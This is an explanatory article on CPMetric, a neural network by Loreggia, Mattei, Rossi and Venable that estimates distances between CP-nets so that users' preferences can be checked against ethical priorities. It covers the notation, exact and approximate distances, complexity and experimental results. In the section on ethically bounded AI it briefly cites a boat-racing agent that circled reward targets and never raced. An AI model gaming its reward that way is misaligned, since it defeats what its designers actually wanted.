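# Andrea Loreggia's CPMetric and metric learning for value alignment

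## Writing preferences and ethical priorities in the same notation

CPMetric is a neural network that estimates how far apart two sets of preferences are. Andrea Loreggia, Nicholas Mattei, Francesca Rossi and K. Brent Venable, computer scientists at the University of Padova, IBM Research and Tulane University, built it in 2018 and 2019. An AI system that acts for someone or advises them should follow that person's preferences, but only within limits set by ethics, law, social norms or the values of a business. To stay within those limits, the system needs to measure how far the user's preferences stray from them. The exact measure quickly becomes too slow to compute, so CPMetric provides a fast estimate.

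Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues call these outside limits ethical priorities, and hold that they should override preferences when the two conflict. Their usual example is a driver. *Metric Learning for Value Alignment* (2019) describes one who wants to go as fast as possible and to run over certain small animals, in a society whose moral guidelines may conflict with these preferences. *On the Distance Between CP-nets* (2018) gives the example of a hiring committee whose favourite candidates have to be checked against laws and guidelines on gender and minority diversity.

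In these papers, "value alignment" means only keeping a system's decisions close enough to stated ethical priorities while still serving the user's preferences. It doesn't cover where those priorities come from. The work belongs to a wider programme that Rossi and Mattei named and set out in *Building Ethically Bounded AI* (2018). Ethically bounded AI is free to choose how it reaches a goal, but only within limits set by ethical principles. Their motivation included examples of systems that had found unwelcome ways to reach a goal, such as a boat-racing agent that circled through the same reward targets and never raced.

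### Why one notation

If a designer stored the user's tastes as star ratings and the ethics as a list of prohibitions, it would be unclear what it meant for the two to be "far apart". A shared notation would avoid this problem. In *Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly*, Loreggia, Rossi and Venable (2017) observed that ethical principles have the same structure as preferences, since both order the possible decisions by priority. They conjectured that a notation developed for preferences might therefore serve for ethics as well. Rossi and Mattei add a practical advantage, that two rankings in one formalism are easier to compare and combine. They also concede that some systems will need a mixture, such as written rules for the ethics and a learned model for the goal, and that how to measure deviation between the two was still an open question.

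Preferences and ethical priorities can share a notation without being merged into one model. Rossi and Loreggia (2019), in *Preferences and Ethical Priorities*, argue for keeping them separate so that the designer can decide how to combine them and different parties can supply each. The user provides the preferences, while the priorities might come from an employer or a regulator.

Rossi's earlier slides for a 2016 colloquium at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute show one model for the moral order and another for the preferences. A system would merge the two, giving priority to the moral order. By January 2017, Rossi was also considering a distance. *Safety Constraints and Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Making Systems* (Rossi, 2017) lists "Morality as a distance between preference orderings" as one of the project's future directions.

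That phrase goes back to the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen. The 2017 paper takes from his *Choice, Ordering and Morality* (1974) the claim that morality requires judgement among preferences as well as among actions. On this view, a moral code is a ranking of preference rankings. Drivers, for example, rank the things they could do on the road, and a driver who would rather brake for animals has morally better preferences than one who would rather not, whatever either of them ends up doing.

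Loreggia and colleagues then proposed a way to make Sen's idea of a ranking of rankings computable. They would rank every other set of preferences by its distance from one reference model, a "moral CP-net". A CP-net, or conditional preference network, is a graph with tables of statements of the form "all else equal, given this, I prefer x to y". Their proposal is narrower than Sen's idea, because a ranking of rankings need not be based on distance from a single point. It also presupposes that somebody can write down the moral CP-net.

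An alternative was to train a model on dilemmas and their solutions so that it learned ethics from the examples. The 2017 paper says this may be feasible but raises two concerns. Such a system may be unable to explain why it judged one action more ethical than another, and people may not accept that. Its judgements also depend on the training data, so biased or narrow data can lead to bad outcomes. With an explicit model, a doctor or a regulator can read the statements and object to one of them.

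The worry about explanation seems the stronger of the two. Whoever writes a moral CP-net can be as biased as any dataset, but other people can find the line that contains the bias. The group did not reject learning from examples. Alongside the CP-net approach, Rossi and Mattei describe a film recommender that learns from a parent's examples which films a child may watch, and Rossi and Loreggia admit that symbolic methods lag behind learned ones in scale, performance and flexibility. CPMetric is itself a learned model, but it learns only how to measure the distance between two CP-nets, which stay readable.

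In 2017, CP-nets were one of several notations that Loreggia and colleagues considered for representing ethical priorities. They thought hard constraints naturally fit Kant's ethics, with an action being permissible if it is one of several solutions to the constraints, obligatory if it is the only solution, and impermissible if it is not a solution. For utilitarianism, they suggested weighted constraints, where the system minimises a total cost. CP-nets suited theories that rank actions without assigning them numbers. They can also express conditional statements, which the researchers wanted because people's judgments about dilemmas such as the trolley problem change with the context, sometimes for no clear reason.

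*Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly*, a 2017 workshop paper, noted that, as far as its authors knew, nobody had adequately explored distances from a moral CP-net. *On the Distance Between CP-nets* supplied an exact distance and two approximations in July 2018. *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making*, also from 2018, used such a distance in a procedure that checks a user's preferences against ethical principles. In September 2018, Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues released *CPDIST*, the preprint on the neural network, which they renamed CPMetric in their June 2019 revision. They presented *Metric Learning for Value Alignment* at the AISafety workshop of the IJCAI conference in 2019 and published an expanded version as a book chapter in 2020. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with the risks of advanced technology, funded some of the work through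 a $275,000 grant to Rossi at Padova. The grant's abstract already lists CP-nets among the frameworks to adapt, and Loreggia worked on the project as a postdoctoral researcher.

### What a CP-net is

Boutilier and four co-authors introduced the formalism in a 2004 journal article, *CP-nets*. It uses a set of features, each with a finite list of possible values. For a car, the features might be make, model, colour and stereo. An outcome is a choice of value for every feature, so "a red car" is not an outcome because it specifies only the colour.

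Each feature may have parents, which are the other features that can affect the preference over its values. The dependency graph has an arrow from each parent to its child. Each feature also has a table with one statement for every combination of its parents' values, so a feature without parents needs one statement, and a feature with two parents that each have two values needs four. Loreggia and colleagues give the example "Given that the car is a Honda Civic, I prefer red to yellow", where the car's make and model are the condition and colour is the feature.

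A preference that holds "all else equal" compares only options that differ in a single feature. Another of the paper's examples is a preference for red wine over white if the meal includes meat, which ranks two meals that both include meat and differ only in the wine. It does not rank a meal with red wine and a poor dessert against one with white wine and a good dessert.

The driver fits into two features with two values each. Speed is fast or slow, and on meeting an animal the driver either brakes or does not. Let the features be independent for now, so that neither is a parent of the other. The user's CP-net then has two statements:

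- fast is better than slow;
- not braking is better than braking.

Suppose the ethical CP-net contains no objection to speed and differs only on the animals:

- fast is better than slow;
- braking is better than not braking.

To get from statements to a ranking of outcomes, one uses worsening flips. A worsening flip changes the value of a single feature to a less preferred value, according to that feature's table, and leaves everything else alone. One outcome ranks above another exactly when a chain of worsening flips leads from the first to the second. For the user, going from "fast, not braking" to "slow, not braking" is a worsening flip, and going on from there to "slow, braking" is another. So "fast, not braking" ranks above "slow, braking", although no single statement compares the two. The ranking of all outcomes that results is the induced order, and the two nets give these:

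| Outcome | In the user's order | In the ethical order |
|---|---|---|
| fast, not braking | best | middle |
| fast, braking | middle | best |
| slow, not braking | middle | worst |
| slow, braking | worst | middle |

In each column the two middle outcomes are unranked against each other. In the user's column, for example, "fast, braking" and "slow, not braking" each contain one thing the user likes and one thing the user dislikes, and any route from one to the other includes a flip for the better and one for the worse. Classical CP-nets cannot express indifference, as *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets* (2018) points out, so two distinct outcomes are never tied. Either one ranks above the other or the net leaves them incomparable. An order that leaves some pairs incomparable is a partial order.

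Most people would surely put driving slowly and braking above driving fast and not braking, but the ethical column leaves this pair unranked because nothing in the ethical net expresses that animals matter more than speed. A designer can't always add the missing priority. For example, no CP-net on these two features induces the order "fast, braking", "slow, braking", "fast, not braking", "slow, not braking", from best to worst. Getting from the second outcome to the third takes two flips, and in either sequence one of them would be an improvement. Loreggia and colleagues had already identified this weakness of CP-nets for ethics in 2017. Because some orderings have no CP-net, the model may only approximate the "true" ethical ordering.

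### Adding a condition

Now let the user's view of braking depend on speed. When driving fast, the user still prefers not to brake; when driving slowly, the user prefers to brake. Speed has become a parent of braking, and the braking table has two lines where it had one. The chain of worsening flips now runs through all four outcomes:

fast, not braking → fast, braking → slow, braking → slow, not braking

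One extra line in a table has changed two of the six pairs of outcomes. "Slow, braking" and "slow, not braking" have swapped places, and "fast, braking" now ranks above "slow, not braking", the only pair that was unranked before. Dependencies tend to remove unranked pairs. Loreggia and colleagues argue in the distance paper that, among CP-nets that fit one common ordering of the features, those with no dependencies leave the most pairs unranked, and that each real dependency removes at least one such pair.

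The example also shows why the authors compare the induced orders rather than the tables. A small edit to a CP-net can rearrange a large part of its order, and how much depends on which feature the edit touches. Counting the table lines that differ between two nets would miss this.

The group makes two assumptions in all its work on distance. The dependency graph must have no cycles, so braking cannot depend on speed while speed depends on braking. Every arrow must also represent a real dependency, so the parent's value must make at least one difference in the child's table. Because the graph has no cycles, the induced order is a consistent partial order with a single best outcome. That outcome can easily be found by giving each feature without parents its preferred value, then following the arrows and choosing each remaining feature's preferred value given its parents' values.

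### How quickly the numbers grow

With n features of two values each, there are 2ⁿ outcomes. The driver example has four outcomes. Loreggia and colleagues' worked example is a net with four features, in which eight statements determine an order over 16 outcomes, or 120 pairs. Twenty independent features would have more than a million outcomes but need only 20 statements. Loreggia and colleagues call CP-nets compact for this reason, although the saving depends on features having few parents, because each additional two-valued parent doubles the length of a feature's table.

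The number of different CP-nets grows much faster than the number of outcomes. Two features allow 12 CP-nets, four without a dependency and eight with one. Three features allow 488, four allow 481,776, and seven allow more than 5.24 × 10⁴⁰. Precomputing every distance is already impractical with four features, which give about 116 billion pairs of nets. Each new pair therefore needs its own calculation. With seven features, directly comparing two induced orders covers 8,128 pairs of outcomes, and that number roughly quadruples with each additional feature.

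## Measuring the distance between two preference orders

Loreggia and colleagues compare two induced orders by adding up their disagreements over every pair of outcomes. They call the total the Kendall tau distance (KTD), after a measure for complete rankings that Maurice Kendall published in 1938. Their version, from *On the Distance Between CP-nets*, also handles orders that leave some pairs unranked.

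They wanted the distance d to be a metric. That requires four things of any CP-nets A, B and C:

- d(A, B) is never negative;
- d(A, B) = d(B, A);
- d(A, B) ≤ d(A, C) + d(C, B), so a detour through a third net is never shorter than the direct route (the triangle inequality);
- d(A, B) = 0 exactly when A and B induce the same order.

The last condition is demanding for value alignment because a distance of zero means that the user's order and the ethical order are identical, not merely compatible.

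### Counting disagreements

KTD gives each pair of outcomes a penalty and sums the penalties:

- 0 if both nets rank the pair the same way, or if neither ranks it;
- 1 if they rank it in opposite ways;
- p if only one of them ranks it.

The value of p must be at least 0.5 and below 1. Suppose one order ranks outcome i above outcome j, another ranks j above i, and a third leaves them unranked. On this pair, the first two orders are 1 apart, and each is p away from the third. If p were below 0.5, the two distances to the third order would add up to less than 1, and the triangle inequality could fail. Keeping p below 1 makes a pair that only one order ranks count for less than a reversal. Loreggia and colleagues also exclude p = 1 so that, among nets that fit a common ordering of the features, each net has only one net farthest from it.

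The table below lists the six pairs of outcomes for the driver with two independent features. The middle columns show which outcome in each pair ranks higher.

| Pair | User's order | Ethical order | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast, not braking / fast, braking | fast, not braking | fast, braking | 1 |
| slow, not braking / slow, braking | slow, not braking | slow, braking | 1 |
| fast, not braking / slow, braking | fast, not braking | unranked | p |
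| fast, braking / slow, not braking | unranked | fast, braking | p |
| fast, not braking / slow, not braking | fast, not braking | fast, not braking | 0 |
| fast, braking / slow, braking | fast, braking | fast, braking | 0 |

The total is 2 + 2p, or 3 at p = 0.5, the value the 2018 experiments used. If the user instead prefers to brake when driving slowly, a reversal and a one-sided pair remain, and the total falls to 1 + p, or 1.5.

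Raw totals grow with the number of features, so Loreggia and colleagues divide by the number of pairs that at least one of the two nets ranks. In the driver example, all six pairs count, so the distance is 3/6 = 0.5 for the first user and 1.5/6 = 0.25 for the one who sometimes brakes. Leaving out the pairs that neither net ranks matters more in larger nets. A net with nine independent features ranks only 19,171 of its 130,816 pairs, about 15%, so dividing by all the pairs would make even two completely opposed nets of this kind seem close.

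The triangle inequality holds even though the divisor changes from one pair of nets to the next. A third net can enlarge the divisor only by ranking pairs that neither of the other two ranks, and each such pair adds p to the third net's distance from each of them, for a total of at least 1.

The later papers, *CPMETRIC* (Loreggia, Rossi and colleagues, 2018) and *Metric Learning for Value Alignment* (Loreggia and colleagues), instead give the number of outcomes as the divisor for KTD. That cannot be right for a distance meant to lie between 0 and 1. Two fully opposed nets with two independent features reverse five pairs over four outcomes, so their distance would be 5/4, whereas the original rule gives 5/5 = 1. With seven independent features, it would be about 16. Both papers put their training distances between 0 and 1, so the error is probably in the text and not in the data.

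### Estimating the distance from the tables

The 2018 paper offers two approximations that avoid listing the outcomes. I-CPD, short for Induced CP-net Distance, works for any two acyclic nets and was later the baseline for CPMetric.

It starts by giving each feature the same parents in both nets. If braking depends on speed in one net only, the other net's braking table gets a copy of its single row for each speed. The copies leave the induced order unchanged, but now the two tables line up row by row. I-CPD then finds the rows on which the nets differ and gives each one the weight

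2^(m − 1 − parents + children),

where m is the number of features, and "parents" and "children" are the numbers of features directly before and after the row's feature in the graph. Without the children, the weight is the number of pairs that the row settles directly, which are pairs of outcomes that differ only in this feature. Each child doubles the weight, as a rough allowance for the longer chains of worsening flips that the row affects. Finally, I-CPD divides the sum by the largest sum possible.

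In the driver example, only the braking row differs. Braking has no parents or children, so its row has weight 2^(2 − 1) = 2. The speed row would also have weight 2 if it differed, so I-CPD is 2/4 = 0.5, the same as the exact distance.

The printed formula for the largest sum has one term per feature, which works when no feature has a parent. If braking depends on speed, the braking table has two rows but the formula counts only one, so two fully opposed nets would score 6/5 instead of 1. Counting every row fixes this error. For the user who brakes only when driving slowly, the corrected formula gives 1/6, or about 0.17, while the exact distance is 0.25.

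O-CPD, or O-legal CP-net Distance, instead turns each partial order into a complete ranking and divides the number of pairs that the two rankings order differently by the total number of pairs. To build the rankings, it needs an ordering of the features in which no feature depends on a later one in either net. It then ranks outcomes by the first feature, breaks ties by the second, and so on.

The choice of ordering can change the result. With speed first, the driver's two rankings are

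- user: fast, not braking; fast, braking; slow, not braking; slow, braking;
- ethics: fast, braking; fast, not braking; slow, braking; slow, not braking.

They reverse two of six pairs, so O-CPD is 1/3. With braking first, they reverse four, and O-CPD is 2/3. Both orderings are legitimate here because neither feature depends on the other. O-CPD in effect treats the first feature as the most important, although neither net includes that priority. A designer who used O-CPD for ethics would have to choose the ordering carefully, because that choice could change whether the system judges the same driver close to the guidelines or far from them.

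### What the 2018 tests found

Loreggia and colleagues also derived a bound on O-CPD's error. Each pair that at least one net leaves unranked can raise the result by at most 1 or lower it by at most p. They acknowledge that the bound is very loose because CP-nets can leave most pairs unranked, so they turned to experiments.

The researchers lacked real-world data, so they generated CP-nets at random, 1,000 for each size from two to nine two-valued features. In nets with up to six features, a feature could have all the others as parents; in larger nets, it could have at most five. For a pair of nets with nine features, computing the exact KTD took about 32,929 milliseconds on average, and the approximations took about 27. The exact method was faster in very small nets because the approximations also need time to line up the tables. If the exact method's running time only quadrupled with each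 added feature, as the number of pairs of outcomes does, computing one distance between nets with 15 features would take about a day and a half.

They then took triples of nets and checked whether each approximation agreed with KTD about which of two nets was closer to a third. When the nets shared a feature ordering, O-CPD was wrong in about 9% of cases and I-CPD in about 13%, and neither rate changed much with net size. Both did better than two standard vector measures, cosine similarity and Euclidean distance, applied to an unweighted list of which table rows matched, so weighting the rows does help.

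For nets without a shared ordering, only I-CPD applies, and its mean percentage error settled at around 7%. That figure may understate the error, because the printed formula averages (KTD − I-CPD)/KTD without taking absolute values, so overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. An average error is also a poor guide to how often an approximation puts two nets in the wrong order, which matters when a system has to choose between them.

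### Is the exact distance hard to compute?

The known method is slow, and by Proposition 3.2 of the 2018 paper, no algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether KTD is zero unless P = NP. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. Few computer scientists believe that P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

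The same paper says that I-CPD is zero exactly when KTD is zero, and that I-CPD can be computed in polynomial time. Computing I-CPD would then show in polynomial time whether KTD is zero. For the acyclic, minimal nets that the paper uses, both claims can hold only if P = NP.

The KTD between two minimal CP-nets is zero only when the nets are the same, which one can check by reading them side by side. A CP-net always ranks two outcomes that differ in a single feature, using one row of that feature's table. If two minimal nets have different arrows or different rows, they must rank at least one such pair in opposite ways. Loreggia and colleagues use much the same argument to prove that O-CPD is a metric. Fargier and Mengin (2021), in *A Knowledge Compilation Map for Conditional Preference Statements-based Languages*, prove more generally that deciding whether two CP-nets induce the same order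 takes polynomial time, because each net has a standard form that is quick to compute.

Proposition 3.2 cites Santhanam, Basu and Honavar (2013), *Verifying Preferential Equivalence and Subsumption via Model Checking*, for the claim that checking whether two CP-nets are equivalent is NP-complete. That paper's abstract describes a practical method for checking whether two sets of "all else equal" statements are equivalent, and it mentions no hardness result. Their later tool, described in *CRISNER* (2015), handles richer languages as well as CP-nets. Fargier and Mengin show that equivalence is hard to check in some richer languages, where the conditions of statements can be any logical formula, because it then includes checking whether two formulas mean the same thing. Perhaps the proposition applies a result about a wider class of languages to CP-nets, where it is false.

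Testing whether KTD is zero is easy, but computing its value when it isn't zero may be hard. The exact method takes exponential time, and Loreggia and colleagues conjecture that the problem is intractable. There is good reason to suspect this, because KTD sums over all pairs of outcomes, and Fargier and Mengin report that deciding whether one outcome ranks above another in an acyclic CP-net is NP-hard. (It is easy if the dependency graph is a polytree, in which at most one route connects any two features, ignoring the direction of the arrows.) This isn't a proof, since a sum can sometimes be easier to compute than its parts. *Metric Learning for Value Alignment* states that the metric is NP-hard but gives no argument, so the hardness of the general case remains a conjecture in these papers.

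### Earlier and later distances

*CPMETRIC* and *Metric Learning for Value Alignment* also incorrectly describe KTD as "the first formal metric" for the distance between CP-nets. In a master's thesis at North Carolina State University, *Interest-Matching Comparisons using CP-nets*, Wicker (2006) had already compared the induced orders of CP-nets to match people with similar interests on social networks. Wicker and Doyle (2007) presented the work at the AAAI conference under the same title.

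A year later, Wicker and Doyle (2008) set out the distance formally in *Comparing Preferences Expressed by CP-networks*. They treat each order as a set of ranked pairs and count the pairs that belong to only one of the two sets. A pair that the two orders rank in opposite ways counts twice, since each set contains its own version, and a pair that only one order ranks counts once. For nets over the same features, this count is exactly twice KTD at p = 0.5, before any scaling. It is 6 for the driver example, where KTD is 3, and 9 for Wicker and Doyle's own worked example, where KTD is 4.5. The 2018 paper added an adjustable p and two approximations, but the count underlying KTD at the setting it tested dates from 2008 or earlier.

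Its more modest claim, to be the first tractable distance between CP-nets, has a similar problem. Wicker and Doyle had complained of the exact measure's "terrible computational properties" and proposed a substitute that compares the tables row by row, which takes polynomial time if the number of parents is bounded. In 2022, Alkhiri and Mouhoub proposed a related measure in *Constrained CP-nets Similarity* for nets whose constraints rule out some outcomes. It requires both nets to have the same dependency graph and constraints, and it gives the share of single-feature comparisons on which their tables agree.

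Neither measure gives extra weight to a feature that others depend on, and this can lead to wrong comparisons. Wicker and Doyle state that if the exact distance puts one net no farther away than another, their substitute will agree. A three-feature example contradicts them. The reference driver prefers fast to slow, prefers to brake and sound the horn when driving fast, and prefers to do neither when driving slowly. Driver B differs only in preferring slow to fast. Driver C shares the reference driver's preference about speed but has the opposite preferences about braking and the horn at both speeds. B's order reverses 16 pairs of the reference order and C's reverses 10, so C is closer. Yet B's tables differ from the reference driver's on only four single-feature comparisons and C's on eight, so both row-by-row measures put B closer. I-CPD, with every row counted in its divisor, gives B a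 distance of 2/3 and C a distance of 1/3, because it gives more weight to the row for speed, on which the other two features depend.

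## How CPMetric learns the distance and how well it does

CPMetric learns to estimate distances from examples, an approach called metric learning, whereas I-CPD uses a hand-written rule. The network receives many pairs of CP-nets with their exact distances, and training adjusts it until its estimates come close. Researchers hope the trained network will also give good estimates for CP-nets outside its training data.

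### Turning a CP-net into numbers

The network needs input of a fixed size, so Loreggia and colleagues write each CP-net as two matrices. The first describes the dependency graph. It begins as an adjacency matrix, which has a row and a column for every feature and a 1 wherever one feature depends on another. They then convert it into a normalised Laplacian, a standard rescaling that accounts for how many connections each feature has.

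The second matrix holds the preference statements, with one row per feature and one column for every combination of values of all the other features, whether or not they are parents. Each cell records which value the user prefers given that combination. For the driver who brakes only when driving slowly, the matrix has two rows of two cells. The speed row is "fast, fast", because this driver prefers fast with or without braking. The braking row is "not braking, braking", where the first entry is for fast and the second for slow.

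With n features, the statement table has n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ cells, or 448 for seven features. Each cell ranks one pair of outcomes that differ in a single feature, and the table covers every such pair. The network therefore receives 448 of the 8,128 pairwise comparisons directly and has to estimate the effect of the other 7,680, which depend on chains of worsening flips.

CPMetric learns from CP-nets and not from the much larger orders they induce, as Loreggia and colleagues stress, but its input table loses most of the nets' compactness by listing every combination of values. A net with seven independent features needs only seven statements, but its table has 448 cells. The table also makes the graph redundant in principle, since a feature's parents are exactly the features whose values change the entries in its row. The Laplacian may still help by giving the network this information in a more convenient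 form.

### From two nets to one distance

CPMetric is a Siamese network, meaning it passes its two inputs through matching encoders. The encoders compress each CP-net into a shorter list of numbers, called a code. CPMetric joins the two codes and passes them through dense layers, where every unit takes input from every unit in the layer before. In the regression version, the last layer outputs a single number, the estimated distance. In the classification version, it picks which of ten equal intervals between 0 and 1 the distance falls in.

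The researchers also tried giving the encoders a head start with autoencoders. An autoencoder compresses its input into a code and then rebuilds the input from that code, so it can learn without any distances. They trained the autoencoders for 100 epochs, or passes through the training data, and transferred the weights from the best epoch to CPMetric, which they then trained on distances for 70 epochs. They compared three variants:

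- no autoencoder;
- a plain autoencoder, which handles the graph and the statements separately;
- a "Siamese autoencoder", which joins the codes for the graph and the statements and splits them again before rebuilding each part.

They hoped that joining the codes would let the network use more of the information in a CP-net. The autoencoder's loss, a measure of how badly it rebuilds its input, fell almost to zero within three epochs for the statements but levelled off at about 0.15 for the graph.

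This design doesn't guarantee that the output is a metric. Swapping the two nets changes the order in which their codes enter the dense layers, so the estimated distance from the user's preferences to the ethical priorities may differ from the reverse distance. Two identical nets may get a distance above zero, and the distance between two nets may exceed the sum of their distances to a third. Pitis, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *An Inductive Bias for Distances*, confirm that an ordinary dense network guarantees none of the properties of a metric.

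According to Pitis and colleagues, Siamese networks usually satisfy the triangle inequality by taking the Euclidean (straight-line) distance between the two codes. This distance would also make the output symmetric and give identical nets a distance of zero, but it could not reproduce KTD exactly, even for two features. Among the four CP-nets in which the driver's preferences about speed and braking are independent, two nets that differ on one feature are 0.5 apart, and two that differ on both are 1 apart. The nets "fast, braking" and "slow, not braking" are therefore each halfway between "fast, not braking" and "slow, braking". Two points in Euclidean space have only one midpoint, so "fast, braking" and "slow, not braking" would need the same code, although they are 1 apart.

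Pitis and colleagues use a four-node graph with the same structure to show the limits of Euclidean codes. They then build networks that guarantee the triangle inequality without those limits and fit the graph exactly. Their work came after CPMetric and suggests that a successor could have both the flexibility and the guarantee. Symmetry is easier to add, by running CPMetric on both orders of a pair and averaging the results.

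### Training on random CP-nets

For each size from three to seven features, the researchers generated 1,000 CP-nets uniformly at random. They used 900 for training and 100 for testing, repeated this with ten splits, and averaged the results. They paired CP-nets only within the same set, which gave 4,950 pairs per test set, and computed the exact KTD for every pair.

The 900 training nets form 404,550 distinct pairs, but Loreggia and colleagues report a training set of about 800,000 for nets with more than three features. The larger figure makes sense if each pair appears in both orders, which would push CPMetric towards symmetry without guaranteeing it. Only 488 nets with three features exist, so a sample of 1,000 must contain repeats. Unless the researchers removed the repeats, some test nets also appeared in training.

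Most distances in the data lie near the middle of the range, with very few near 0 or 1. When p = 0.5, reversing every statement in one net turns a distance d into 1 − d, so the distances are centred on 0.5. The shortage of small distances is awkward for value alignment, where a system would often have to recognise users who nearly agree with the ethical priorities. CPMetric had few such examples to learn from, and its average error hardly reflects how well it does on them.

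The researchers tried to balance the data by sampling fewer pairs from the middle, but this made the results much worse. For three features, the average error on the classification task rose from 0.27 to 0.63 intervals. They suggest creating more training examples instead, but note that this would require more subjective assumptions about which examples to add.

Uniform sampling also produces few simple nets. A feature with many parents has a long table that can be filled in many ways, so the great majority of possible nets have many dependencies. Only 128 of the more than 5.24 × 10⁴⁰ nets with seven features have no dependencies. If real users and regulators mostly write simple statements, their CP-nets would be very different from those CPMetric trained on.

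### Accuracy against I-CPD

The researchers tested CPMetric on three tasks. In the regression task, it estimates the distance, and its error is measured by mean absolute error (MAE), the average gap between the estimated and exact distances. In the classification task, it chooses an interval, and the error is how many intervals off it is on average. In the comparison task, as in the 2018 tests on triples, it predicts which of two nets, B or C, is closer to a third, A.

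The table gives the best of the three CPMetric variants for each size and task. This slightly favours CPMetric, because a designer would have to choose a variant in advance.

| Features | Regression MAE: CPMetric | Regression MAE: I-CPD | Interval MAE: CPMetric | Interval MAE: I-CPD | Correct comparisons: CPMetric | Correct comparisons: I-CPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0421 | 0.0576 | 0.2734 | 0.4235 | 85.76% | 91.80% |
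| 4 | 0.0242 | 0.0526 | 0.2525 | 0.4515 | 91.78% | 92.90% |
| 5 | 0.0261 | 0.0463 | 0.2831 | 0.3875 | 89.36% | 90.80% |
| 6 | 0.0255 | 0.0405 | 0.2969 | 0.3645 | 87.33% | 90.10% |
| 7 | 0.0252 | 0.0373 | 0.3256 | 0.3340 | 85.12% | 89.90% |

CPMetric estimates distances better than I-CPD at every size. From four features on, its average error is about 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. With seven features, it reaches this after training on only 900 of more than 10⁴⁰ possible nets, so it has learned something general about random CP-nets. But its lead narrows as the nets grow, from 54% lower error than I-CPD with four features to 32% lower with seven, because I-CPD improves while CPMetric stays about the same.

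The researchers did not compare either method with always guessing 0.5. Since the distances cluster around 0.5, that comparison would help readers judge how good an error of 0.025 is.

On the classification task, CPMetric's lead almost disappears with seven features, where the variant with the plain autoencoder has a higher error than I-CPD (0.3830 against 0.3340). That variant's results also varied much more between the ten splits than those of the other variants, so training may have gone badly on one or two splits. The autoencoders helped most in the smallest nets, and the best classifier with seven features had no autoencoder.

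The researchers' description of the classification results is too favourable. They report an F-score, a measure of accuracy that ranges from 0 to 1, above 70% for every number of features, but five of the 15 scores are lower, including all three for seven features. They also describe performance as stable, but Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, falls from 0.69 for the best variant with three features to 0.56 with seven. They understate the regression results, reporting a reduction in error of about 30% when it is well above that for four and five features.

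### Why the better estimates give worse comparisons

Loreggia and colleagues describe the comparison task as necessary for value alignment systems, and I-CPD is more accurate at it than CPMetric at every size. They tested both methods on 1,000 random triples of CP-nets per size. With that many triples, a gap of one or two percentage points could be due to chance, so the results for four and five features are close to a tie. The gaps of 6.0 points for three features and 4.8 points for seven are too large to be due to chance. With seven features, CPMetric gets about 15% of comparisons wrong and I-CPD about 10%.

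The paper's text again presents CPMetric's results more favorably than its numbers justify. It reports accuracy above 85% for all the networks, but two of the three variants fall just below that with seven features. It describes the trend in accuracy as flat in one paragraph and negative in another. It also suggests that CPMetric and I-CPD lose accuracy at about the same rate, but between four and seven features, the best CPMetric result falls by 6.7 points and I-CPD's by 3.0.

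Loreggia and colleagues conjecture that CPMetric chooses the wrong net more often, despite having smaller errors, because of the direction of its errors. Suppose net B is 0.50 from net A, and net C is 0.53 from A. A method that overestimates both distances by 0.05 gives 0.55 and 0.58, and correctly picks B. A method that overestimates the first by 0.02 and underestimates the second by 0.02 has smaller errors, but it gives 0.52 and 0.51, and wrongly picks C.

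The driver examples suggest another way I-CPD's errors could be harmless. With every row counted in its divisor, I-CPD gives 0.17 where the exact distance is 0.25. In the three-feature example with the horn, it gives 0.33 and 0.67 where the exact distances are about 0.38 and 0.62. Each estimate is farther from 0.5 than the exact distance. If I-CPD did this consistently, its distances would be wrong but in the right order. Three small examples can't show that it generally does this, but it would be easy to check on the researchers' data.

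Loreggia and colleagues propose training CPMetric with a different objective. The obvious candidate is to train it on triples of nets and penalise it for choosing the wrong one of two nets as closer to the third. This would need no new exact distances, because the correct choice can be worked out from the existing ones. They also suspect that the shortage of very small and very large distances in the training data lowers accuracy. Neither idea has much evidence yet, since they report no experiment that changes the objective, and the early attempt to balance the data failed.

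### Speed and larger nets

CPMetric's clearest advantage is speed. With three features, it takes 0.087 milliseconds on average and I-CPD takes 0.69, so CPMetric is about 8 times faster. With seven features, the times are 0.138 and 4.65 milliseconds, and CPMetric is about 34 times faster. (The text gives these as times per pair and the table's caption as times per triple, but the ratios are the same either way.)

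Some of this advantage may come from hardware. Loreggia and colleagues trained CPMetric on a machine with a graphics processor, which speeds up neural networks considerably, but they do not report whether they timed both methods on the same hardware. The practical benefit also depends on the use. A delay of five milliseconds would hardly matter in a system that checks one driver against one set of guidelines, but it might in a recommender that compares thousands of products.

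Loreggia and colleagues hope that CPMetric can handle larger CP-nets because its running time grows slowly. From three to seven features, its time rises by a factor of 1.6, while I-CPD's rises by a factor of 6.7. But this trend cannot continue indefinitely, because CPMetric takes the whole statement table as input, and the table roughly doubles with each added feature. For 20 features, it would have more than 10 million cells, and a single dense layer of 100 units applied to it would need over a billion weights. I-CPD's tables grow only with the number of parents, so it may well be more practical for a large net with few dependencies.

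Training is a more immediate obstacle, because every training pair needs an exact distance. In the 2018 tests by Loreggia and colleagues, computing one exact distance between nets with nine features took about 33 seconds. At that rate, 404,550 training pairs would take about 154 days on one machine, by a rough calculation that does not appear in the papers. I-CPD needs only 27 milliseconds per pair of nine-feature nets, so even a network that ran instantly would have to replace I-CPD about 490 million times to make up for those 154 days. Many machines could share the work, but the computing time would rise steeply again with ten or eleven features.

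The researchers suggest getting around this by training an autoencoder on small CP-nets and using it as a starting point for larger ones. They have not tested the idea on CP-nets, but there is evidence from a similar problem, estimating graph edit distance. This is the smallest number of changes to nodes and edges that turns one graph into another. It is also hard to compute exactly, and researchers have trained many neural networks to estimate it. In *Computing Approximate Graph Edit Distance via Optimal Transport*, Cheng, Yan and colleagues (2024) trained networks on graphs with at most ten nodes and tested them on larger ones. These networks did worse than networks trained on graphs of all sizes.

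*Revisiting the Generalization of Neural Graph Edit Distance Models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 methods on 11 collections of graphs, including molecules, social networks and computer programs. On the collection they were trained on, 18 of the 20 had a lower typical error than the best conventional approximation. On other collections, even the best method had about 1.6 times the approximation's error. CPMetric could similarly lose its lead over I-CPD if it were applied to real people's CP-nets instead of random ones.

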